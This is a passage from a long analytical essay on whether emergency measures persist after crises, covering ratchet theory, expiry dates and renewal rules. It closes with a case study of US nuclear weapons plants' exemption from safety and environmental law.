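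*Does Technology Drive the Growth of Government?* (Cowen 2021) offers a partial explanation for why older wars left smaller states behind them. Large institutions need a level of communications, organization and coordination that became possible only in the late nineteenth century, and big government was one result. This is compatible with much of what Higgs says, because technology may determine how large a state can become while crises determine when it grows.

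Caplan found the Swedish example persuasive for years, until he saw that the Second World War had raised government's share of national product by 25 percentage points in Sweden, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen argued that spending later returned to its long-run trend. Caplan answered that the trend had changed in the 1930s and that spending fell only part of the way back after the war. One reader's point that the answer depends on where the trend line starts seems right, so a single country's chart cannot settle the matter.

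Higgs joined the discussion to complain that it had little to do with what he had claimed. But Hanke and Higgs (2001) had written in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* that crises shift the trend line of government's size and scope upward, so checking whether Sweden's trend moved is a fair test of the claim about size.

Samuels (1993), in *The Growth of Government*, objected to how Higgs describes government. He argued that Higgs's explanation depends on a particular ideological view of law and the economy, which leads Higgs to misjudge the extent of economic command and control and to neglect other explanations. Safety exemptions show why the description matters. After a ministry waives a safety interlock rule, the law still protects the owner's right to run the factory and dismiss a worker who refuses to use an unguarded press. The waiver changes whom the law protects, but it is not obvious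 that it reduces government's role in the factory.

### Tests on government spending

In *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-run Government Expenditure*, Durevall and Henrekson (2010) tested the ratchet on Sweden and the United Kingdom from the early nineteenth century to 2006. They compared it with Wagner's law, named after the nineteenth-century German social scientist Adolph Wagner, who proposed that government's share of the economy rises as a country gets richer.

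Durevall and Henrekson test for the ratchet by estimating separately how government spending responds when income is above its trend and when it is below. A ratchet requires the two responses to be unequal. Suppose spending is 40 percent of national output. If each recession raises the share by 2 points, because output falls while spending does not, and each recovery lowers it by only 1, the share reaches 50 percent after ten cycles. If each recovery lowered it by the full 2 points, the share would still be 40 percent.

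They found some lopsidedness between the world wars, but it seemed short-lived. The evidence was stronger for Britain from 1948 to 2006, but the cause there was rapid spending growth in good times, which a theory about crises does not predict. They concluded that the ratchet is not a general cause of government growth. Wagner's law did little better. It fitted the periods from about 1860 to 1913 and from 1920 to 1975, but not the early decades of industrialization or the years since the mid-1980s. Sweden's spending share fell from 60 percent in 1980 to 54.3 percent in 2006, so even a very large state can shrink. When they allowed for the population's share of children and old people, the relationship between income and spending was stable from 1920 to 2006, which leaves less of the growth in spending to attribute to the Depression or the Second World War.

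Durevall and Henrekson's ratchet test suits some versions of the theory better than others. It directly addresses the economist Richard Bird's argument that ordinary recessions push the spending share up. Higgs, like Peacock and Wiseman, was concerned with a few great upheavals. Durevall and Henrekson treat the two ideas as variants of one hypothesis because they look alike in the data, but a country's spending share could fall back after every ordinary recession and still never return to its earlier level after a world war.

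Durevall and Henrekson report mixed results from the few other direct tests for ratchets. A 1977 study by Diamond found no displacement effect. Goff found in American data for 1889 to 1995 that shocks to spending persisted, particularly after 1930. Hercowitz and Strawczynski found that spending in developed countries rises more in expansions than it falls in contractions, but that this affects government's share of output only temporarily.

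The broadest test gives the ratchet theory some support. Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, tracked 69 countries over time to study growth crises between 1975 and 2015. Government size and regulation increased more after a crisis when the left was in power. Bjørnskov and Rode also found "some evidence" that certain crisis policies tend to become permanent, whatever the ideology of later governments. On average, a change of government did not clearly reverse these policies, which is evidence against explaining their persistence by party ideology alone. The study does not show which policies lasted, and a slump differs from a war in that there is usually no enemy to justify keeping them.

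*Crises and government* (2018), a chapter in a book on economic freedom, also finds that currency crises were associated with an increase in the size of government over the following five years and a larger increase over ten. In Higgs's theory, by contrast, government expands quickly and then gives up part of the gain. A slow rise over a decade might mean that a crisis changes what voters want, as Higgs also believes, or that countries with growing governments are more likely to have currency crises.

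### What spending figures miss

Higgs responds to such tests that spending figures leave out much of what a crisis changes, including laws and beliefs. This is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to refute, because changes in belief are difficult to date. A 2012 Econlib post asked whether the typical voter of 1890 really staunchly supported free trade and opposed redistribution. If not, part of the ideological change that Higgs attributes to crises may never have happened.

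*Autocratization by Decree*, by the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, came closer to measuring power. It covered 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to decline while under a state of emergency. If 4 percent of democracies declined in an ordinary year, for example, 7 percent would decline under a state of emergency, so most would not decline. Emergency powers may not cause the decline, either. A president who already plans to weaken the courts has a motive to declare an emergency, as Tushnet's theory would suggest, and the war or unrest behind the declaration could damage democracy on its own. The study also covers decline during emergencies, and a country that declines may later recover.

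*Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, a study of regulatory restrictions in American states, reports that those related to COVID-19 grew by 0.41 percent between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72 percent between 2020 and 2021, with most of the increase in Democratic states. The study presents this as a ratchet, but its figures stop in 2021, during the pandemic, so they cannot show whether any of the increase lasted.

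None of this evidence is much use for studying exemptions. If the labor ministry waives the interlock rule and dismisses the inspectors who enforced it, government spending falls. Workers and their families bear some of the losses from the resulting injuries, and those losses do not appear in the budget. Spending data could therefore show retrenchment in a country where every wartime exemption became permanent. A count of restrictions would miss the waiver, because the rule has not been repealed. An index of regulation might record it, but as liberalization. Bjørnskov and Rode note that earlier studies found both more intervention and more deregulation after crises. If a crisis leaves behind new price controls and weaker factory safety, an average of the two might show no change.

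### How long ordinary policies last

*Persistence in Policy*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, examines how long policies last when no crisis was involved. It tracks more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in close referendums since 1900. Policies that pass easily may last simply because they are popular, and looking at close votes reduces this problem. A proposal that gets 50.5 percent of the vote is probably about as popular as one that gets 49.5 percent, so a later difference between the two is probably due to whether they passed.

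Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Freitas-Groff attributes this mainly to people no longer thinking about the issue after the vote, so narrow defeats tend to last just as narrow victories do.

An emergency measure's long life is weak evidence that the crisis made it last. Even if 40 of every 100 wartime exemptions were still in force after twenty years, the same could be true of exemptions passed in peacetime. To show that emergencies make measures more durable, a researcher would need to compare the two groups.

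This finding also weakens part of Posner and Vermeule's case, because it suggests a lasting effect does not require a special mechanism. Suppose a legislature grants 10 exemptions in an ordinary decade and 50 in a decade of war, and 40 percent of each group survive for twenty years. The wartime exemptions are no more durable than the others, but 20 remain, compared with 4 from the ordinary decade. Some of the extra 16 would have passed eventually without the war. The rest are a lasting effect of the crisis, caused only by the burst of legislation and the usual neglect afterwards.

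The comparison with referendums is limited, though, because a policy that voters approve normally stays until somebody repeals it, while a waiver with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it. Inattention would therefore preserve the policy but end the waiver.

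## The case that the outcome depends on how the measure is written

The third view of emergency measures starts from the difference that an expiry date makes. Its supporters doubt that crises have one usual result. For each measure, they look at who has to act for it to end and what rule applies once it has ended.

In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen describes a 1789 debate over James Madison's proposal that the first federal law on import duties expire on a set date. Some members of Congress thought this unnecessary, since a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block a repeal. If the law has an expiry date, either can block its renewal instead, which shifts the advantage from those who want to keep the law to those who want to end it.

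The legal default also matters. Suppose one country waives its interlock rule for the length of a war, while another deletes the rule and promises to write a new one afterward. The first country's rule returns automatically when the war ends, but the second country has no rule until officials write one, and factory owners can lobby against every draft.

### The case for expiry dates

Gersen argues that temporary and permanent laws differ formally only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but that this matters a great deal because passing any law is hard. He recommends temporary laws for newly recognized dangers. Legislators who respond to a new danger know little about it, and a frightened public may be overestimating it. A second vote a few years later lets them decide again with what they have learned, after the fear has faded. It also gives lobbyists a reason to be honest,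 because legislators who were misled at the first vote can punish them at the second.

Gersen is cautious about how far this goes. Because a bill is temporary, legislators may examine it less carefully and opponents may let it pass. Like Higgs, he expects interest groups to pay less for a favor that may soon expire, but he notes that smaller groups that could not afford a permanent law can then afford a temporary one. He also sees no necessary link between an expiry date and how long a law lasts. Congress let its 1994 ban on certain assault weapons lapse after ten years, whereas Japan spent twenty years extending or re-enacting "temporary" laws to help its textile industry.

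Gersen's main example turned out badly for his argument. After the September 11 attacks, the companies that insure insurers stopped covering terrorism. By April 2002 more than a dozen firms were selling terrorism insurance again, at much lower prices than earlier in the year. Congress still passed a law that November under which the government would share insurers' losses from terrorism for three years. A coalition of bankers, builders and property owners had pressed for it. Gersen thought the law might have been unnecessary, so it is the kind of law that a second look should end. Congress instead extended it in 2005, 2007, 2015 and 2019.

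Other evidence on expiry dates is also discouraging. In the late 1970s, about half the American states passed laws that would close agencies unless a periodic review justified them. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen cites, found that these reviews had abolished only trivial regulations that would probably have gone anyway. Kysar (2011) argues that expiry dates do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. According to *After the sunset*, a temporary law can still affect what people do after it lapses, even where their conduct never depended on enforcement.

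### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, wanted renewal to become harder each time. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), he proposed these steps for emergency powers after a terrorist attack:

1. The executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting, or two weeks if it is not.
2. A simple majority of the legislature can continue the emergency for two or three months.
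3. Continuing it for another two months takes 60 percent.
4. The two months after that take 70 percent.
5. Every later extension takes 80 percent.

Ackerman was thinking of detention without the usual evidence. He expected that no divided society would sustain an 80 percent majority for long unless the attacks continued. Legislators who did not want to look weak could vote for the emergency at first and against it later, when their votes would count for more. In the House of Representatives, 88 votes out of 435 could end an emergency at the last step. Ackerman noted that 115 members of the House that passed the PATRIOT Act had sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80 percent of the issues it scored.

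Ackerman preferred requiring a larger legislative majority for each renewal to setting a fixed time limit. Poland's constitution sets such a limit, allowing an emergency of up to ninety days and one extension of up to sixty, after which it must end even if the danger continues. Ackerman feared that officials facing a real danger would then break the law. South Africa's constitution is closer to his proposal because extensions beyond the first few months need 60 percent of the National Assembly. But the governing party held 266 of the 400 seats when he wrote, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party's votes.

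The same rule could apply to a safety exemption. If the munitions companies needed 80 votes in a legislature of 100 to renew their waiver, the press operators' union would need only 21 to end it. That would offset much of the advantage the companies gained by rebuilding their production lines. It would help the chemical company's neighbors less, because someone would still have to persuade 21 legislators to vote against an exemption over an invisible gas.

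Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge worried in their reply, *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), that repeated votes would polarize the legislature. Groups whose members mostly agree tend to move toward extreme versions of their shared view, so undecided legislators might join the majority. Tribe and Gudridge admitted that nobody could know this in advance. They also observed that even an emergency that ends on schedule lasts for hundreds of days, and that once the label "emergency" exists, politicians will find it hard to tell victims' families that an attack does not deserve it.

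Tribe and Gudridge's best objection is that emergency measures spread beyond the emergency. After September 11, a court upheld an Illinois law library's refusal to admit a man whose identification lacked his current address, partly because such security was now normal. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act as ordinary legislation, and Tribe and Gudridge asked what in Ackerman's scheme would prevent a second or third such act. They also argued that promising an end to emergency measures makes people less watchful. The scheme has a similar gap for exemptions. If a temporary waiver needs 80 votes and a permanent change to the factory act needs 51, the companies will ask for the permanent change. Ackerman's rule would work only if it also covered ordinary laws that continue emergency measures.

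### The National Emergencies Act

The United States already had a general law on ending emergencies, and Ackerman thought it had failed. In the early 1970s a special Senate committee found that four declared emergencies had never ended. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one over the banking crisis of 1933, Harry Truman one over the Korean War, and Richard Nixon two, over a postal strike and the balance of payments. The Kennedy administration had used Truman's emergency as the legal basis for an embargo on Cuba. Congress had passed at least 470 statutes giving presidents extra powers during an emergency.

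The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the old emergencies all at once, with two years' notice, and nobody had to show that any particular one had become unnecessary. Congress could still exempt individual measures, and in 1977 it let presidents continue the Cuban embargo year by year, although the emergency behind it was over.

The act set three limits on future emergencies. An emergency would lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. Each house of Congress was to meet every six months to consider ending it. Majorities in both houses could end it by a resolution that the president could not veto. Congress had rejected a stricter amendment that would have ended an emergency after thirty days unless Congress voted to extend it.

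None of the three limits worked as intended. A president can renew an emergency just by publishing a notice and informing Congress. By 2004, according to Ackerman, neither house had ever held one of the six-monthly meetings, and the courts had decided that they could not force Congress to hold them. The Supreme Court removed the third limit in 1983, when it ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by resolutions that never go to the president for signature. Congress amended the act in 1985, and a president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they lacked the two-thirds majorities to override him. A president with the support of 34 senators can therefore keep an emergency going for a whole term,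 whereas under Ackerman's rule 21 senators could end it.

Jimmy Carter declared the oldest emergency still in force in November 1979, in response to the seizure of American hostages in Iran. Iran freed them in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). In September 2026, President Trump renewed for the 25th time the emergency declared after the September 11 attacks (Zhang, 2026).

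In February 2019, 30 national emergencies were in force, according to a Congressional Research Service count reported in *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019). By March 2026 the number had grown to 48, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. President Trump declared another in August (White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026). In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), the legal scholar Ilya Somin urges Congress to start enacting limits.

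Presidents may have had cause to renew these emergencies. Iran and the United States remained enemies after the hostages came home, and a president who let the emergency lapse would lose the legal basis for some of the sanctions. The same 2019 count also listed 21 emergencies that had ended. Congress helped to end the COVID-19 national emergency in April 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution terminating it about a month before he had planned to. But the act is a poor test of whether expiry dates work, because the official who decides on renewal is the one who would lose the powers.

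### The PATRIOT Act's expiring sections

Congress itself had to renew the surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act of 2001. Vermeule recounts that House Republicans insisted on expiry dates for many of the most disputed sections, over vehement objections from the president's negotiators. Sixteen sections were due to lapse at the end of 2005. After some short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent in March 2006, with slight changes. It kept expiry dates for the other two, which covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and court orders for business records (section 215).

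Congress then moved the date for these two sections six times between 2009 and 2019. The 2015 renewal was very different from the others. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the government was using section 215 to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The section was due to expire in June 2015, and several senators refused to extend it unchanged. It lapsed for a day before Congress passed a law that renewed it and banned the bulk collection. This is the sort of correction Gersen hoped for, although it depended on a leak, since the public had not known about the program at the earlier renewals.

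In March 2020 both sections lapsed, although no majority had decided that the powers were unnecessary. The two houses had passed different bills to renew them, but President Trump threatened a veto and the House leadership withdrew the final vote. The law then reverted automatically to its form before the PATRIOT Act. Under that earlier law, the FBI could demand records only from a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms. It could still use the lapsed powers in investigations that had begun before they expired.

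Fourteen of the sixteen sections became permanent at the first real vote, and the other two ended after more than eighteen years. That record supports the pessimists more than it supports Gersen. Yet the two sections that ended would probably still be law if Congress had made them permanent too, because in 2020 their opponents could not have passed a repeal over a veto. The form of the law does not fully explain the contrast with the national emergencies. Surveillance affects American voters and has organized critics, whereas most of the emergencies support sanctions on foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections.

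### What repeated renewal does to the odds

A measure that needs renewal ends the first time renewal fails. If its chance of passing each renewal is 95 percent, its chance of surviving ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. If the chance each time is 80 percent, the result is about 11 percent. A moderate difference in support therefore becomes a large difference in how long measures last.

The interval between renewals also matters. If each renewal has a 95 percent chance of passing, a waiver that comes up every year has a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty years. One that comes up every five years needs only four renewals, so its chance is 81 percent.

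The calculation assumes that the odds of renewal never change, and Coate and Morris give a reason to doubt this. Suppose a waiver has an 80 percent chance at its first renewal, before the companies have rebuilt their factories, and a 99 percent chance at each later one. Its chance of surviving ten renewals is then 73 percent rather than 11. Such a measure is more likely to end at the first renewal than at the other nine combined. The Defense Production Act, which Congress has repeatedly renewed since the Korean War, may have lasted because its odds followed a similar pattern.

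Renewal rates can also rise when no measure has become more likely to be renewed. Take 100 waivers, half with a 95 percent chance of renewal each time and half with an 80 percent chance. The average chance at the first renewal is 87.5 percent. After ten renewals, about 30 of the stronger waivers and 5 of the weaker ones remain, and their average chance is nearly 93 percent. The average rises because more of the weaker waivers have lapsed, but an observer might conclude that the waivers had become entrenched.

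Expiry dates could increase the number of measures that last. Suppose a legislature would pass 20 of 100 proposed exemptions if they had to be permanent, but 50 if each needed yearly renewal. If each exemption has a 95 percent chance of renewal each year, about 30 of the 50 are still in force after ten years, compared with 20 if they had to be permanent. If the chance is 80 percent, only about 5 are left.

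### Where the three views disagree

Some evidence fits all three views. An exemption that has lasted thirty years could reflect a ratchet, a continuing danger or a badly written law. The views differ more clearly on four questions.

| Question | Crises leave permanent changes | No general tendency | The outcome depends on design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do expiry dates end measures? | Seldom. Legislators renew the measures or make them permanent. | Only when the danger has passed, and a repeal would then have ended them anyway. | Often, if many people must agree to renew. Seldom, if one official can do it. |
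| Do exemptions with organized beneficiaries end? | Rarely, and least of all when firms have invested in them. | About as often as other exemptions. | Yes, if the beneficiaries must win a new vote. No, if they only have to block a repeal. |
| What share of a large batch lasts? | A large share, well above the share for similar peacetime measures. | About the same share as in peacetime. | Very different shares within the batch, depending on the legal form. |
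| What ended the measures that did end? | A scandal, an accident or a strong opponent. | A judgment that the danger was over. | The arrival of a date when nobody had arranged a renewal. |

The first column simplifies, since Higgs has more faith in expiry dates than Gross does.

The second question is the most useful for studying safety exemptions, because firms that save money by ignoring a rule are usually organized. Laws that shield manufacturers from lawsuits are a good test because some had expiry dates and others did not. For the third question, the COVID-19 waivers come closest to a complete set of cases. Answering the fourth requires studying measures that ended, which writers on emergencies have mostly neglected.

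## US nuclear weapons plants and their exemption from safety and environmental law

The plants that made American nuclear weapons had a safety exemption for about four decades, and lost part of it between 1984 and 1992. The exemption began in wartime, when the Army's Manhattan Project built the first plants in secret and hired companies to run them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the plants to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave the government a monopoly on bomb materials and strict control over information about them.

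The arrangement fits the definition of an emergency measure only loosely, because Congress set no expiry date and did not present it as temporary. Congress made a wartime practice permanent just as the next crisis, the Cold War, was beginning.

### How the weapons agency came to regulate itself

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own nuclear reactors if the Atomic Energy Commission licensed them, but it required no license for plants that contractors ran on the commission's behalf. As a result, only the agency that set the weapons plants' production targets oversaw them. Congress split the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing of private reactors, while the weapons plants went to the agency that became the Department of Energy in 1977 and still needed no license.

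The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 left a similar gap because it does not apply where another federal agency uses its own legal powers to protect workers. The Atomic Energy Commission had such powers over its contractors, so the new federal safety inspectors stayed out of the weapons plants.

The plants' exemption from environmental law was less clear. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Water Act did not cover the radioactive materials that the Atomic Energy Act regulates. The same year Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste, which requires a permit to store or dispose of it. Waste that falls under the Atomic Energy Act is exempt only where applying both laws would be inconsistent. The Department of Energy concluded that the weapons plants needed no hazardous waste permits, even for ordinary chemicals.

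In 1946 weapons plants were exempt from very little, because few federal pollution rules existed. The exemption grew without any official having to ask, mainly because Congress kept passing laws that applied to everyone else.

### Fernald

The plant at Fernald, Ohio, near Cincinnati, turned uranium ore and compounds into metal for the reactors that made plutonium. It ran from the early 1950s until 1989 on a 1,050-acre site, according to Judge Boyce Martin's 1990 appeals court opinion in *State of Ohio v. Department of Energy*. Its official name was the Feed Materials Production Center, and some neighbors thought it made animal feed.

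Late in 1984 the public learned that the plant's dust collectors had leaked nearly 300 pounds of uranium. Residents also learned that nearby wells contained uranium, which the department had known since 1981. They sued, and in 1989 the government agreed to settle for $78 million. A study for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that the plant had released about 300 metric tons of uranium into the air.

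When production stopped, Fernald held about 2.5 billion pounds of waste and 2.75 million cubic yards of contaminated soil and debris. The main cleanup lasted until 2006 and cost $4.4 billion. Ohio had sued the department in 1986, when Fernald still had no hazardous waste permit, and the fines at stake came to $250,000, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992). Even if Ohio had been able to collect such fines every year from the beginning, they would have given managers little financial reason to change how they handled waste. The power to stop work by refusing a permit would have mattered far more.

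### The ruling on the Y-12 plant

The first successful challenge to the exemption came from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Y-12 plant made weapons components. Early in 1983 a federal employee alleged pollution problems there. That May the Department of Energy admitted that Y-12 had released about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups, the Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation (LEAF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the department in LEAF v. Hodel.

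The department relied on the exclusion in the hazardous waste law and argued that compliance would force it to disclose classified information. While the suit was pending, the Department of Justice wrote an opinion on how the two laws might conflict. Its examples included rules that would reveal secret nuclear data or prevent work Congress had authorized.

In April 1984 the judge ruled that the hazardous waste law applied to Y-12. The secrecy argument was weak because the law already let the president exempt a federal site for up to a year at a time if the "paramount interest" of the country required it. A department that wanted to keep a secret could ask for that exemption and did not need to be outside the law altogether.

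The ruling did not settle what to do about waste that was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. *RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #38*, a campaign newsletter, explained at the time that under a 1987 federal rule the EPA and the states would control the hazardous chemicals in such waste, while the radioactive part would stay under the Atomic Energy Act.

The Department of Energy took years to bring its weapons plants into compliance with environmental law. The Sierra Club sued over waste at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made the plutonium cores of bombs. In April 1990 a federal judge ruled that the hazardous waste law covered that waste, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy* (1990). In August 1991, seven years after the Y-12 ruling, the court found that the department was storing mixed residues at Rocky Flats without a permit. By the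 mid-1990s, outside agencies routinely issued permits, reviewed reports and inspected operations at Oak Ridge, according to the department's report on the site, *Environmental Compliance*.

### The safety board and the FBI raid

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small independent agency that examines the weapons plants and publishes recommendations. The secretary of energy has to answer each one publicly but may reject it. The board cannot issue a license, impose a fine or close a plant. The Department of Energy was no longer the only body making technical judgments about its own safety, but it still made the final decisions.

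On June 6, 1989, FBI and EPA agents raided Rocky Flats to search for evidence of environmental crimes. The plant stopped making plutonium cores later that year and never resumed. In 1992 Rockwell International, which had run the plant, pleaded guilty to ten environmental offenses and agreed to pay $18.5 million. Prosecutors charged no individuals, although members of the grand jury had wanted some charged.

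The prosecution used a weakness in the exemption. States and federal prosecutors can rarely punish the United States, but the government had always hired companies to run its plants, and a company can be convicted. The government had agreed to cover these contractors' liability for nuclear accidents, but this did not protect them from criminal charges.

### Department of Energy v. Ohio

Ohio and the department settled nearly all of the Fernald lawsuit, leaving the courts to decide only whether a state could fine the federal government for past violations. The department conceded that it needed permits and that a court could fine it for disobeying an order to comply. But it argued that it owed nothing for past violations because of sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can sue the government for money unless Congress has consented.

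A district court agreed with Ohio, and in 1990 an appeals court mostly did too. About two dozen states and the National Governors' Association filed briefs supporting Ohio. In April 1992 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the department. Justice David Souter wrote that Congress must waive immunity in unequivocal words, which judges should read narrowly. Ohio had cited sections of the water and hazardous waste laws that let citizens sue polluters, including the United States, and that refer to the laws' penalty provisions. Souter replied that the penalty provisions apply only to "persons", and that each law's general definition of a person leaves out the United States.

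Ohio also argued that the Clean Water Act makes the United States liable for "civil penalties arising under Federal law". The Court had no good explanation for this phrase. Souter suggested that Congress might have been preparing for a later amendment, or that a drafter might have been mistaken or careless. The Court held that the phrase was too unclear to waive immunity.

Suppose a state discovers that a federal plant has stored waste illegally for ten years. The state can get a court order, and the plant owes fines only if it disobeys the order. It owes nothing for the ten years of illegal storage. Ohio argued that federal agencies would not comply with the law on those terms. Souter thought this too pessimistic, because fines for defying a court can be as high as fines for past violations. His argument holds once the state has discovered the violation and won an order, but it is weaker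 for a plant that operates in secrecy, where the state may not discover the violation for decades.

That October Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act. It made federal agencies liable for state fines for past violations of hazardous waste law and required the Department of Energy to draw up plans for treating its mixed waste. Each house had passed a similar bill the year before, so the ruling did not prompt the legislation, though it may have sped up its passage. The act did not amend the Clean Water Act, so the Court's decision still protects federal agencies from state fines for past water pollution.

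### What remains of the exemption

| Outside control | Basis of the exemption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licensing | Written into the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Still exempt |
| Federal workplace safety inspection | Written into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 | Still exempt; the department enforces its own rules |
| Hazardous waste permits | The department's reading of the 1976 hazardous waste law | Ended by the 1984 ruling and later cases |
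| State fines for past hazardous waste violations | Sovereign immunity | Ended by Congress in 1992 |
| State fines for past water pollution | Sovereign immunity | Still exempt |

The Energy Department's claim that it did not need hazardous waste permits rested on its own interpretation of an ambiguous clause, so one judge could overturn it. The exemptions from licensing and workplace inspection are written into statutes, and only Congress can end them. In 1995 an advisory committee recommended that outside regulators take over nearly all oversight of the department's nuclear safety. The department began to plan for the change, but the idea was dropped in 1999. Congress instead ordered the department to write binding worker safety rules for its contractors. The department issued them in 2006 and fines contractors that break them.

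Because the Department of Energy regulates itself, it can also relax its own rules. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to approve privately built test reactors itself, without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and set a goal of having three running by July 4, 2026. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its internal safety orders for these reactors without public notice. It reported that the new orders required less record-keeping and raised the radiation dose a worker could receive before an official accident investigation. The changes were not aimed at the weapons plants, but they show how easily the department can change safety requirements that appear only in its own orders. A hazardous waste permit is harder to change because a state can hold the department to it.

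States do use that power. On December 4, 2026, New Mexico moved to revoke the hazardous waste permit of the country's only underground repository for nuclear waste, near Carlsbad, Susan Montoya Bryan reported for the Associated Press. According to Scripps News, the state cited federal officials' failure to deal with deteriorating drums at another site, Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The Energy Department needs the repository, so the permit gives New Mexico influence over both sites.

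### What the cleanup costs

In the early 2020s, the Department of Energy estimated its environmental liability, the expected cost of cleaning up its sites, at more than $500 billion. Much of this is for Hanford, in Washington state, which made most of the plutonium for the American arsenal and stores millions of gallons of radioactive waste in underground tanks.

Estimates of the cleanup cost are very uncertain. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2026 that the Department of Energy could save up to $210 billion at Hanford by grouting some of the less radioactive tank waste, or setting it in a material like cement. Because the choice of method at one site can change the cost that much, the total is better given as a range. A GAO audit of soil and old landfills at twelve sites found that the department could not readily state the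 cost of cleaning them up. Dabbs (2025) reported in *DOE can't pin down costs, schedules for nuclear cleanups* that the figure for eight of the sites was about $15 billion over the next 60 years.

The cleanup requirements set now influence how much everyone will eventually pay, said Nathan Anderson, a GAO official quoted in Federal News Network's *The future of a cleanup site can shape the cost of cleaning it up* (2026). About 45 percent of posts in the office responsible for the cleanup were vacant in May 2026, after several rounds of voluntary resignation, according to Acharya's *Congressional watchdog raises alarm over staff shortage at DOE nuclear waste cleanup office* (2026).

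Not all of the $500 billion is a cost of the exemption. Making plutonium would have created dangerous waste under any rules, and some of the liability comes from nuclear energy research. Nobody knows what the plants would have spent, or how much less they would have produced, if they had obeyed ordinary law from the start. But the people who made the savings did not pay the later costs. A manager who saved money by dumping waste in a pit in 1955 could meet that year's production target and would have retired long before the cleanup had to be paid for.

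### Groom Lake

The power that had weakened the secrecy argument at Y-12 was soon used elsewhere. In 1994 workers from the secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51, and the widows of two other workers sued the Air Force and the EPA. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the plaintiffs said that throughout the 1980s the Air Force and its contractors had regularly emptied drums of toxic waste into trenches the size of football fields, doused it with jet fuel and burned it. They wanted the government to obey hazardous waste law and tell them what the workers had breathed.

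The suit had some effect. EPA staff inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995, but the workers could not see the results. In August 1995 the judge, Philip Pro, rejected the argument that national security exempted those results from the law. *Court Rules Against Military in "Area 51" Suit* (1995), a press release from the George Washington University National Law Center, quotes Pro calling the argument "illusory" and "unpersuasive". The government had until October 2 to declassify the information or get a presidential exemption.

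The exemption President Clinton signed on September 29, 1995, covers only rules that would require disclosing classified information (White House, 1995). It did not permit the Air Force to burn waste in open trenches. But a worker who cannot find out what was burned will struggle to prove a violation, so a narrow exemption from disclosure can protect a much wider range of conduct.

The exemption lasted a year, and presidents renewed it annually, the Las Vegas Sun reported in *Document extends secrecy on Area 51 in southern Nevada* (2003). The latest renewal on the public record appears to be the one President Bush signed on September 16, 2003, also for one year. Bush reported it to Congress the following January, as the law requires, in a *Message to the Congress on the United States Air Force Operating Location* (2004). The journalist Matthew Phelan wrote in a 2022 records request, *1994-1997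 EPA Reports on Area 51 / Groom Lake / Nellis*, that no president had published another since. Unpublished renewals may exist, but the lack of published ones casts doubt on the common claim that presidents still renew the exemption every year.

If the exemption did lapse, little changed for the workers. Their case against the Air Force had failed because the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a court. The judge found that this made a trial impossible, according to the appeals ruling published by Justia. The plaintiffs argued on appeal that the presidential exemption should replace the privilege, because only the president can grant the exemption, and has to notify Congress and renew it yearly. They lost, and in 1998 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Because the privilege has no expiry date, the government could do without the exemption.

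EPA told Phelan that it had no records matching the request. In 2005, a manual for the F-117A stealth fighter became public. It listed the hazardous by-products of burning wreckage. The watchdog group POGO argued in *Presidents and DoD Hide Behind Secrecy Shield at Area 51* that the workers had wanted this kind of information.

Presidents still use the same kind of power. In April 2026 the White House's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations in Idaho, Oregon, and Nevada* (2026) exempted the training flights from water pollution rules. A second determination, on November 10, 2026, exempted firefighting, including fire retardant drops, from the same rules until November 2027. Both documents mention a pending lawsuit, and the Groom Lake exemption also came during one. Yearly exemptions like these seem most useful to a government that is about to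 lose in court.

### Why part of the exemption ended

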